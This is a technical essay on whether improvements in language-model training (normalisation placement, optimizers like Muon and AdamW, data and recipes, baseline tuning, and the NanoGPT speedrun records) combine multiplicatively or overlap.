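Pre-norm's advantage seems to be stability. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) compared the two placements on the same translation task in 15 combinations of optimizer settings. Post-norm training diverged in 7 of them, while pre-norm never did. But in the 8 settings where post-norm worked, it beat pre-norm 7 times. A better initialisation method made post-norm stable and kept its performance. Warm-up alone was not always enough, as an 18-layer post-norm model still failed when the warm-up was extended from 8,000 steps to 32,000. The gain from pre-norm therefore depends on depth, initialisation and learning rate, and pre-norm can perform worse than post-norm when post-norm trains stably.

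### Optimizers and attention

Gundlach and colleagues give Adam as an example of an improvement whose value depends on the architecture. Their Transformer needed 1.67 times as much compute with SGD as with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Yet the developers of most leading LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp. RMSProp adapts the step size for each parameter, as Adam does, but usually lacks Adam's running average of past gradients. Gundlach and colleagues trained their own LSTM using AdamW with that average switched off.

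One proposed reason is that the curvature of the loss varies greatly between parts of a Transformer, so no single step size suits them all. The evidence that Transformers differ from LSTMs in this respect comes mostly from developers' choices, and measuring the interaction would require well-tuned versions of all four combinations.

A more recent case involves Muon, an optimizer that many developers now use instead of Adam for a network's large weight matrices. Muon evens out the running average of a matrix's gradients, so that each update changes the matrix by about the same amount in every direction. This makes training more efficient, but it can cause problems in attention. A Transformer computes a raw score, or logit, for how much one token should attend to another, and then converts the scores into weights. If the logits grow too large, nearly all the weight falls on one token and training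 becomes unstable.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that, as it scaled up its models, exploding logits occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW. To train Kimi K2, it combined Muon with a limit called QK-Clip, and the loss did not spike once over 15.5 trillion tokens (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi K2*). If the largest logit in any part of the attention mechanism exceeds a threshold after an update, QK-Clip scales down the weights that produce the logits there, which brings the largest one back towards the threshold. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model trained with Muon and QK-Clip.

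QK-Clip does nothing while attention logits stay below its threshold. An add-one test on a system with AdamW might therefore show no gain, while a leave-one-out test on a large system with Muon might show that training collapses without it, and both results would be correct.

Whether QK-Clip is needed also depends on the rest of the system. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that logits did not explode in a 160-million-parameter model that used Muon and applied RMSNorm inside attention. In *Musec*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) change Muon itself, reducing only the largest components of its update instead of making all components equal. Their method stayed stable at settings where existing versions of Muon diverged, and matched their performance when both were well tuned. If it works as well in the largest models, it could make QK-Clip unnecessary.

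### Improvements that fail in a new setting

If components depend on one another, an improvement that works in one laboratory's system may do nothing in another's. Narang and colleagues tested this by implementing more than 40 published modifications to the Transformer in the same codebase at Google, with fixed training settings. Most gave no meaningful improvement.

The Transformer modifications that helped in Narang and colleagues' study were mostly small changes such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, designs that used more parameters or computation, or methods originally developed in the codebase the study used. The success of this last group suggests that improvements come to rely on details of the system around them. Two initialisation methods, Rezero and Fixup, did so badly with the study's standard optimizer that the researchers switched them to Adam. RMSNorm had a lower final loss than LayerNorm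 in the ordinary Transformer (1.821 against 1.838), but a higher one when combined with Rezero (1.875 against 1.858). However, these losses came from single runs, and the two Rezero versions were almost equal earlier in training.

The methods may also have failed because their original results were lucky or came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 methods to check the new implementations, and all six who replied said the implementations were correct. They also tried to improve one method, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best cut the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. Poor tuning was therefore part of the problem for this method, but a modest search did not close the gap.

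Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They scored each version on 12 benchmarks and ran the baseline three times to estimate the noise. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two modifications improved the model significantly.

HybridNorm uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward steps. When Zhao and colleagues scaled the model to 3 billion parameters and from 24 to 28 layers, training collapsed soon after the warm-up ended, with all three random seeds. They attribute this to the known instability of post-norm in deep networks. They did not retune the settings, so a longer warm-up or lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

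They also tested a few combinations. QK-Norm, which normalises the vectors that attention compares, raised the smaller model's average score by 0.5 percentage points. Selective Attention, which lets the model mask distracting tokens, raised it by 0.4 points. The two together raised it by only 0.2 points. In the larger model, the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points separately and 1.2 points together. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the baseline varied by about 0.2 points between runs. But at both sizes the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes are substitutes. An improvement can therefore also fail in a new setting because the system already contains something with the same effect.

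### Five newer components in sixteen combinations

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of interactions. The baseline was a Transformer with 51 million parameters, trained on 300 million tokens. The five changes were a mixture of experts, Muon in place of AdamW, extra normalisation, a gate on the output of attention, and a hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer. Sengupta used a fractional factorial design, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two random seeds each.

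Averaged over the combinations, the mixture of experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and extra normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made almost no difference. The mixture-of-experts models had about three times as many parameters in total as the others, but used a similar number on each token. The version with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 for both seeds.

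The interactions were small but mostly consistent between seeds. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.024 less in models with the hybrid design than in models without it. Extra normalisation and the mixture of experts each lowered the loss by about 0.022 more when the other was present. If we use the scaling exponent of 0.093 and irreducible loss of 1.9 from Gundlach and colleagues, these differences correspond to interaction factors of roughly 0.87 and 1.14.

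These interactions are much weaker than the one between post-norm and warm-up, and they nearly cancel out. The ten pairwise interactions add up to a change in loss of less than 0.01. If only pairs interacted, the individual gains from a leave-one-out study of the same five changes would have a product about 5% above the joint gain. A researcher who saw only the product and the joint gain could easily conclude that the components were independent, and would miss the overlap between Muon and the hybrid and the benefit of combining experts with extra normalisation.

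The gate's effect is harder to explain. Sengupta kept the number of active parameters roughly constant by making the feed-forward layers narrower, so the experiment tested whether a gate is a good use of those parameters. Adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, but the average effects and pairwise interactions in the 16 combinations predict an increase of about 0.001. The difference is several times larger than the noise between runs. The most likely explanation is an interaction among three or more components, which this design cannot separate from the pairwise ones. Sengupta did not train a model with the other four changes and no gate, so it is still unclear whether the gate helps in the full system.

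## Improvements that do part of the same work

Two improvements are often substitutes because they relieve the same limit on training, so the second has less left to gain. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 60 of which are wasted because the updates are unstable. Improvement A removes half of the waste, which cuts the total to 70 units, a 1.43-fold gain. Improvement B removes two-thirds of the waste, which cuts the total to 60 units, a 1.67-fold gain. If a developer adopts both, B removes two-thirds of the 30 wasted units that A leaves, and the run takes 50 units. The joint gain is 2-fold, while the product of the separate gains is 2.38, so the interaction factor is 2/2.38, or 0.84.

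In this example, B still removes two-thirds of the waste, but there is less waste to remove. Neither improvement reduces the 40 useful units. The overlap is larger if A removes only waste that B would also remove. The run then takes 60 units with both improvements, and B has made A obsolete.

When two improvements relieve different limits, their combined gain can exceed the product of their separate gains. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, of which instability wastes 30 and repetitive text wastes another 30. Removing either source of waste cuts the total to 70, a gain of 1.43 times. Removing both cuts it to 40, a gain of 2.5 times, which is more than the 2.04 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. In this simple model, gains multiply exactly only if each improvement cuts total compute by the same proportion whether or not the other is in use.

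### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

Better training text and better model designs seem likely to relieve different limits. Researchers tested this in an experiment published in September 2026. They took one openly published model recipe for each year from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2025 (OLMo-2), and seven public datasets. Each recipe covered the architecture, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

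They trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best split between parameters and tokens each time. Loss on any one text would favour the dataset that most resembled it, so they compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the change in recipe gave 3.7.

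To look for interactions, they trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula in which each score is an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset. The formula explained 88% of the variance in the scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

Their compute figures suggest otherwise. The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44. The researchers also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and reported a joint gain of 1.57 times a year. They did not give the six-year total, but 1.57 a year compounds to about 15 over six years. Their one-standard-deviation range of 1.49 to 1.65 a year gives a total between 11 and 20. The product of the separate gains is therefore about three times the joint gain.

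What this gap means depends on what the researchers held fixed. If they compared datasets using the 2019 recipe and recipes using the 2019 data, then 12.0 and 3.7 are add-one gains, the interaction factor is 15/44, or 0.34, and data and recipes are strong substitutes. If they held the 2025 versions fixed instead, the figures are leave-one-out gains, the factor is about 3, and the two are strong complements. If they held one at its 2019 version and the other at its 2025 version, the gains are successive steps and should multiply to the joint gain, so the gap would have to come from noise or from measuring at different scores. The researchers do not specify in their published account which versions they held fixed, so the direction of the interaction is unknown.

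The figure of 88% does not show that the interaction is small. As explained earlier, score gains can add up even when compute gains do not multiply, and the share of variance explained is a very insensitive test. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that recipes and datasets both improve in seven equal steps. With an interaction factor of 0.34 between the first and last years, separate effects for recipe and dataset would still explain 97% of the variance across the 49 combinations. A factor of 3 would give the same result. This is because the fitted average effects absorb much of the interaction, and the remainder is large only near the corners of the grid.

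Noise probably accounts for some of the unexplained 12%, because each of the 49 scores came from a single run. The benchmark also produced some odd results. For example, the recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it had a lower loss on a separate collection of educational web text.

Better data and better recipes could overlap, for example by preventing the same training problem. When the researchers trained their version of GPT-3 on the Pile, a dataset that mixes 22 sources, its gradients sometimes spiked. Cleaner text might prevent such spikes, but so might the normalisation and better starting values in later recipes. A developer who already had one remedy would gain less from the other. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap.

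### Whether most progress comes from data

The researchers also concluded that most of the progress in this stage of training had come from data. Their experiment supports this conclusion better than it supports the claim of independence. If the joint gain is 15, data accounts for 92% of it on a logarithmic scale when data is adopted first, with a gain of 12, and for 52% when the recipes are adopted first, with a gain of 3.7. This range is the same whether data and recipes are substitutes or complements.

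The result may not extend to other benchmarks or larger models. OLMES tests mostly English prose, and models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse on it than models trained on the older OpenWebText. On a programming test, the Pile might have come out ahead. The researchers also suspect that small models benefit most from clean text, and that better recipes have been valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible. An experiment that stops at 10^19 FLOP would miss that benefit, because it can't test whether a recipe stays stable at 10^25.

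Evidence from larger runs suggests a smaller gain from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3, although the creators of a newer dataset, DCLM, claimed a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the dataset in their own experiments. One participant in an online discussion, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, objected that their results are weak evidence about data in any case, because better data improves performance on practical tasks more than loss on a standard text. A coauthor replied that the team does not claim data must account for the progress its experiments don't explain.

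Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a broader case for data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Training on another model's outputs can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute needed to train BERT first. But the author doubts that data explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still measured very fast progress.

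One can also argue that data and algorithms are too entangled for either to have a definite share. Synthetic text is the output of an algorithm, so an analyst could count it under either heading. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has driven much recent progress, needs a suitable training method, a large supply of problems, and a model that already solves some of them, since a model that always fails never earns a reward. Better data in earlier training helped to produce such models. The method and the problems are of little use without each other, so data and algorithms are strong complements at this stage of training, which the 49 combinations do not cover.

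### Batch size as a substitute for Adam

The researchers who compared recipes and datasets warned that they had tuned little besides the peak learning rate, so the true uncertainty in the recipes' gain is larger than their error bars. Tuning matters because good settings can provide part of the gain that a better algorithm would.

SGD and Adam are a clear example. As described earlier, Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW had a gain of 1.67 over SGD in a small Transformer. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions in which SGD works well. They trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of passages the model processes before each update. They tuned the learning rate and momentum (how much each update relies on earlier gradients) for both optimizers. SGD did much worse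 than Adam with 1,024 passages in a batch but came close with 64. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16, SGD outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

With a fixed amount of text, batches of 1,024 allow only one-sixteenth as many updates as batches of 64. Adam can compensate by making more progress per update when the batch is larger, but SGD mostly can't. Small batches and Adam are therefore substitutes, because both address SGD's need for many updates.

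The smaller batch doesn't increase the FLOP needed for training, which depend on the number of tokens and not on how the developer groups them. But developers of large models spread each batch over thousands of chips, and small batches would leave most of the chips idle, which a comparison in FLOP doesn't capture. These developers therefore can't use this substitute for Adam in practice.

Gundlach and colleagues measured their gain of 1.67 using settings that Srećković and colleagues recommend for SGD, including batches of 64 and a momentum of 0.98. They also used shorter passages (128 tokens instead of 512), so large batches can't explain the remaining gap, but short training might. They trained their model for about 9,000 updates, compared with about 40,000 for the 160-million-parameter model at the same batch size, and Srećković and colleagues found that the gap between the optimizers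 narrows as training continues.

### Claimed speedups against a tuned baseline

AdamW has since become the standard baseline for newer optimizers. Developers have typically claimed that their optimizers train models about twice as fast as AdamW, and in one case three times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that much of the claimed speedup came from weak baselines. Several of the comparisons had run AdamW with the settings OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast.

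Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. They changed one setting at a time and kept each change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They repeated this for models of several sizes and different amounts of text. To calculate each optimizer's speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match that optimizer's loss.

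No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all work on whole matrices of weights. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion. SOAP's developers had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and the speedup they claimed, 1.4 times, was among the closest to the new measurements.

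The gains from tuning AdamW and from switching to a new optimizer can overlap. Suppose, as a rough example, that each change alone makes training 2 times as fast as with untuned AdamW. Multiplying the two gains predicts a joint gain of 4. If the new optimizer is only 1.3 times as fast as tuned AdamW, the joint gain is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6, and the interaction factor is 2.6 / 4 = 0.65.

Some of the overlap is between the optimizers themselves. NAdamW changes only how AdamW uses momentum, and Muon includes a similar form of momentum. Wen and colleagues found that at 1.2 billion parameters, both gave a speedup of about 1.1 times over AdamW, and Muon no longer had a clear lead. A developer already using NAdamW would gain little more from Muon at that size.

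### Real overlap and false gains

A gain that shrinks after tuning may still have been real. Suppose developers had been training models with a poor learning rate. Changing either the optimizer or the learning rate would have reduced the compute they needed, so the two improvements are true substitutes, and an estimate of progress should count that saving once. If developers were already using good settings and only the researchers' baseline was poor, nobody saved any compute and the gain is an artefact of the comparison.

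The GPT-3 settings could fall into either group. OpenAI used them in 2020, so finding better ones was progress. But a researcher who compares a new optimizer with them in 2025 credits the optimizer with savings that other developers may have made years earlier.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows how such overlap can arise. Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every update. Most developers who use Muon keep the decay strength constant, while a variant weakens it as the learning rate falls. When Xin used the same settings for both methods, the variant had a gain of 1.52 over constant decay in models with 1.9 million active parameters. When Xin tuned each method separately, the gain fell to 1.03.

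The shared settings had too much decay for both methods. The variant applies only 73% as much decay over a whole run, so it was closer to the best amount. Developers could get most of the benefit by keeping the decay constant and choosing a lower value. This explanation may be incomplete, because the best settings under a different learning-rate schedule did not fit it. Dividing the gain with tuning by the gain without it gives an interaction factor of about 0.68, if we treat both gains as constant over the small range of losses involved. Xin also found that the small advantage left after tuning was consistent across four random seeds and grew in larger models.

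Sophia, another optimizer, seems to be a false gain. Its developers claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, and they had tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the text properly, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Careful tuning did not reveal the problem because the fault was in the shuffling.

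### When tuning increases the gain

New optimizers also need tuning, and poor settings can hide their advantage. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that poor tuning was why the speedups in other studies faded in larger models. Tuning a large model fully takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to adjust the settings as the model grows, but a rule that works for AdamW may not work for Muon.

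Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and worked out how its learning rate should change with the model's width and depth. They also reduced the weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, its gain at the largest size fell below 1.1. The better rule therefore raised Muon's gain by a factor of at least 1.27, while AdamW already had near-optimal settings, so Muon and the better rule are complements.

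| Comparison | Model size (parameters) | Gain with weak or borrowed settings | Gain after better tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizers over AdamW (Wen and colleagues) | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | Usually about 2, as their developers claimed | At most 1.4, and 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Weakening over constant weight decay (Xin) | 1.9 million active | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Muon over AdamW (Qiu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | Under 1.1 | About 1.4 |

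Tuning reduces the gain from a new method if the original settings favoured that method, and increases it if they favoured the old one. Whether tuning and the new method are substitutes or complements can therefore depend on which settings count as "untuned".

Wen and colleagues fitted a separate rule for choosing each optimizer's settings, based on 12 combinations of model size and data, and applied it at 1.2 billion parameters. They checked the rule against a full search at that size only for AdamW, where it came within 0.003 of the best loss, so Muon's settings could have been further from the best. Their speedup of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters also comes from runs with up to eight times as many tokens per parameter as Qiu and colleagues used.

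Small errors in loss matter here. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute, which is as large as the advantage they measured for Muon.

Extrapolating from their runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that both SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. They set the learning rates so that each optimizer's updates had a similar average size. Qiu and colleagues consider this the wrong way to scale Muon's learning rate, so the results may understate its advantage. Muon's gain over AdamW in large models is therefore probably real, but most likely well below the factor of 2 that early comparisons suggested.

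*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all groups of parameters performs much better than basic Muon. In the same benchmark, two optimizers that smooth out noisy gradients beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite, and they think the main reason for the disagreement is batch size. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smoothing is most useful when small batches make the gradients noisy, and larger batches already remove some of that noise.

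### The cost of tuning and of each update

Tuning also uses compute, and some optimizers need more tuning than others. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classifiers. They then calculated how much worse a developer would do, on average, by trying only a random subset of these configurations. With one trial, the loss averaged over training was 13.7% above the best available for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten trials, it was 0.7% above for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. A developer who can run only a few trials would therefore fall further short of the best available loss with Muon than with AdamW, although the result depends on which configurations were in the pool.

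With the best configurations, Muon won every comparison on equal amounts of data, but AdamW won on equal training time for both language models, which had 18 million and 34 million parameters. Muon's updates took more than half of the training time, while AdamW's took about 9%. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon on a single chip, and Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the overhead of such optimizers to under 10%. The published speedups mostly leave this overhead out. Wen and colleagues count tokens, and Qiu and colleagues count the model's operations but not the optimizer's. A 1.4-fold speedup on either measure shrinks to about 1.27-fold if the optimizer makes each training step 10% slower.

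## Many changes stacked in sequence: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which more than 80 records have built on one another. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 4%. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In May 2024, Karpathy's program took 45 minutes to reach the target.

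Each contestant modifies the current record-holder's code. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the repository that hosts the contest, forbid altering the stream of training text. Unless a change affects only the code's speed, the contestant must also run the code enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The record fell below three minutes in January 2025 and reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026. A month later, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that an automated research system had achieved a time of 77.5 seconds, 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program.

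| Record | Date | Main change | Time (minutes) | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | Rotary encoding, tuned learning rate | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | October 2024 | Four changes to the architecture and starting values | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | October 2024 | Muon's work shared among the chips | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention | 5.03 | 1.43 |
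| 18 | January 2025 | Lower cap on logits | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| 29 | September 2025 | Flash Attention 3 and other changes | 2.73 | 1.03 |
| 41 | October 2025 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 2.35 | 1.01 |

### What each step measures

Each record's gain is the previous record's time divided by the new record's time. Multiplying the gains always gives the total speedup, whether or not the changes interact, so the product isn't evidence that the changes are independent. Each gain includes the change's interactions with everything already in the code, and would have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

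The gains multiply exactly only if every record is timed the same way and reaches the same loss. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21 and later reran it with newer software, which raised its time from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes although the method was the same. They also found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. These errors are small, about 3% for the timing.

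The speedrun measures time, whereas a compute-equivalent gain measures operations. A contestant can save time without saving operations, for example by using less precise arithmetic. A 2026 analysis estimated the operations behind each record and attributed only a factor of about 1.1 of the whole speedup to such savings. This must be a net figure, because two upgrades to PyTorch, the software library the contestants use, together gave a factor of 1.12. Other changes presumably reduced the number of operations but made the chips run less efficiently. Karpathy's program was also well optimised for the hardware from the start, so there was less time to save in this way.

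In April 2026, another analyst used an AI model to help classify the 77 records up to that point by the source of their ideas. Together, the records had made training about 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 (55% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale), ideas that contestants had substantially adapted contributed 3.0 (32%), and ideas invented in the speedrun contributed 1.6 (14%). Muon's first record accounts for about half of the invented share.

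These shares depend partly on timing. The first 20 records mostly brought an old design up to date with published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions, but by then contestants had removed most of the waste. If the later ideas overlap with the earlier ones, the breakdown understates how much the later ones would have helped in 2024. The breakdown also gives each record a single label, although record 5 combined four changes.

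### Changes that replaced or retuned earlier ones

Early versions of the code split the text into passages of 1,024 tokens and let each token attend to all earlier ones in its passage. Record 12 switched to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that lets the developer specify which tokens can attend to which, and processed a stream of about 64,000 tokens at a time. This gave a gain of 1.43. Ten months later, record 29 replaced FlexAttention with the faster Flash Attention 3 and changed the maximum document length and the attention window schedule. Together these changes saved 4.9 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes roughly 3 of those seconds to Flash Attention 3.

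The factor of 1.43 still belongs in the running product, because record 29's gain was measured against a system that used FlexAttention. But it no longer corresponds to any part of the current code. A leave-one-out test of FlexAttention is impossible now that the code doesn't use it, and putting it back in place of Flash Attention 3 would slow training. The current code keeps record 12's restriction on which tokens attend to which, but implements it differently.

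Muon has a similar history. It uses a procedure called Newton–Schulz to even out each update. Record 38 replaced Newton–Schulz with a more accurate procedure, Polar Express, and saved 0.4 seconds. Record 41 then replaced Muon itself with NorMuon.

Contestants have also removed parts of the original network. Record 17 dropped an attention layer, among other changes. Record 30 dropped the first feed-forward layer, after a test showed that the model depended on it least, and added training steps to make up some of the lost performance. Record 35 dropped the first attention layer. A GPT-2 model needed all of these layers to perform as it did in 2019, but by 2025 contestants could finish faster without them.

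Other records retuned a setting that an earlier record had introduced. Record 9 added a softcap, which squeezes the model's raw scores for the next token into a fixed range, and record 18 halved the cap from 30 to 15. This gave a gain of 1.05 without adding computation. Record 9 may have chosen the wrong value, or the best value may have moved as the code around it changed. We can't tell which from the log because nobody tested a cap of 15 in the older code.

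Records that introduce a new technique often include retuning too. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) added a learned vector for pairs of adjacent tokens and fixed a bug, which together saved 5.6 seconds. It cut training from 1,765 steps to 1,600 and raised the share of the run spent lowering the learning rate from 50% to 55%, because shorter runs seem to need a larger share. The bug fix accounted for 0.5 of the 5.6 seconds. The bug came from an earlier record that had changed how attention heads work in pairs, so the 0.5 seconds is logged under this record but belongs to the earlier one.

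### Changes that needed an earlier one

Muon takes more computation per update than Adam. At first, every chip repeated all of this work. Record 6 divided it among the chips, which gave a gain of 1.16. Record 27 included faster code for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which Muon does repeatedly. The product is symmetric, so the chip needs to calculate only half of it. Neither change would have saved time in a system that used Adam.

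Record 13 gave a gain of 1.08 by starting with a short attention window, so that each token could attend only to nearby ones, and lengthening it during training. This probably depended on record 12, because FlexAttention had made it easy to change the window without slowing the code. Record 31 then added YaRN, a way of adjusting rotary encoding as the window grows, for a further gain of 1.02. YaRN would have been of little use in this system if the window had stayed the same length. Both changes remained useful after Flash Attention 3 replaced FlexAttention.

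We could reasonably credit record 12 with some of these later gains, since it made them possible, but they are not attributed to it in the log. A forecaster who measures an improvement's gain only when it is introduced can therefore miss much of its eventual value.

### Rearranging the ingredients

We can't tell from the log how fast Adam could train a model with the newer architecture, because the contestants never went back to Adam for the whole network after adopting Muon. To find out, Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, combined the more standard changes, such as rotary encoding and a newer activation function, without following their historical order. He left out the unusual changes and tuned one version with Adam and one with Muon. The Adam version took 10 minutes 15 seconds and the Muon version 6 minutes 7 seconds.

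Adding two times from the log completes a rough comparison of the kind used earlier to test for interactions.

| Optimizer | Early architecture | Newer architecture and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 31.4 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Muon | 24.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Muon and the newer architecture may be almost independent, and most of their apparent interaction comes from treating two versions of Muon as the same thing. Muon gives a gain of 1.26 with the early architecture and 1.68 with the newer one, an interaction factor of 1.33, which would suggest that the two are complements. However, the early system used a first version of Muon, which records 4 and 6 later improved, with gains of 1.12 and 1.16. Including those gains raises the 1.26 to 1.63 and lowers the interaction factor to 1.03.

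The two versions differ in more than their optimizer. Srivastava's Adam version uses the same weights to read and predict tokens, while the Muon version caps its logits, and he didn't have enough compute to remove these differences by tuning. Both versions also handle document length differently from the early records. The gain of 1.68 is higher than the roughly 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues measured against a carefully tuned AdamW, so Adam could probably do better here.

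### Small gains and automated search

Karpathy's nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, took many of its improvements from the speedrun. Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that nanochat beat the original GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Two months later, Karpathy had an AI agent search for further improvements, an approach he calls autoresearch. The agent edits the training code, runs an experiment, and keeps the edit only if the result improves. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, every experiment runs for five minutes and uses the same measure of performance. On nanochat, the agent ran about 700 trials on a 12-layer model and kept about 20 changes. Karpathy reported that these changes stacked and also worked in a 24-layer model, where together they cut the time to match GPT-2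 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

That is a gain of 1.12, or about 0.6% per change, and there are good reasons to expect gains this small to stack. If two changes each give a gain of 1.006 by saving exactly the same operations, their interaction factor is 0.994, which is too close to 1 to notice. Two changes with gains of 2 that overlap completely have an interaction factor of 0.5. For a continuous setting, such as a learning rate, halving the size of two adjustments roughly halves their gains but cuts their interaction to a quarter.

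This argument has limits, because weak interactions between pairs can add up. If twenty changes all saved the same operations, their joint gain would be 1.006 instead of 1.12. The argument may also fail when a setting is already close to its best value, because the gain from moving it the rest of the way shrinks as fast as the interaction does. Two settings may then interact strongly even though neither adjustment gains much.

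### How selection favours changes that stack

A search that tests every change on top of the current best tends to keep changes that complement the existing components and reject substitutes for them, because substitutes add little. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept were fewer than 3% of those it tried, so the fact that they stack is very little evidence of how a random pair of published improvements would combine.

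The three students who set the 81.2-second record had tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made the model slower or worse. Two of the unsuccessful changes might have helped a simpler system. The first let the network learn how sharply each attention head should focus, but within 200 steps, training had returned every head to about the existing setting. The second gave attention a neutral place to put its weight when no earlier token was useful, but the model was already using the marker at the start of each document for this.

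The change that worked removes the part of each attention head's output that repeats information the token already carries. At full strength in three layers, it left the loss at 3.282, just above the target. The students then let each head learn its own strength, starting from zero, and extended the change to six layers, which improved the loss enough to cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Selection also favours additions over replacements because, as the students point out, a replacement has to outperform a component that others have tuned for months, while an addition that starts at zero only has to help.

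*QGate*, a series of tests of attention gates, found an improvement that did not carry over to the speedrun's code. The best gate lowered the loss from 4.471 to 4.390 with a warm-up of 2,000 steps, but when the warm-up was 500 steps, the model without a gate beat every version that had one. In August 2026, the project added a learned gate to the speedrun code from January 2025, ran each version with five random seeds, and found that the gate made the loss worse.

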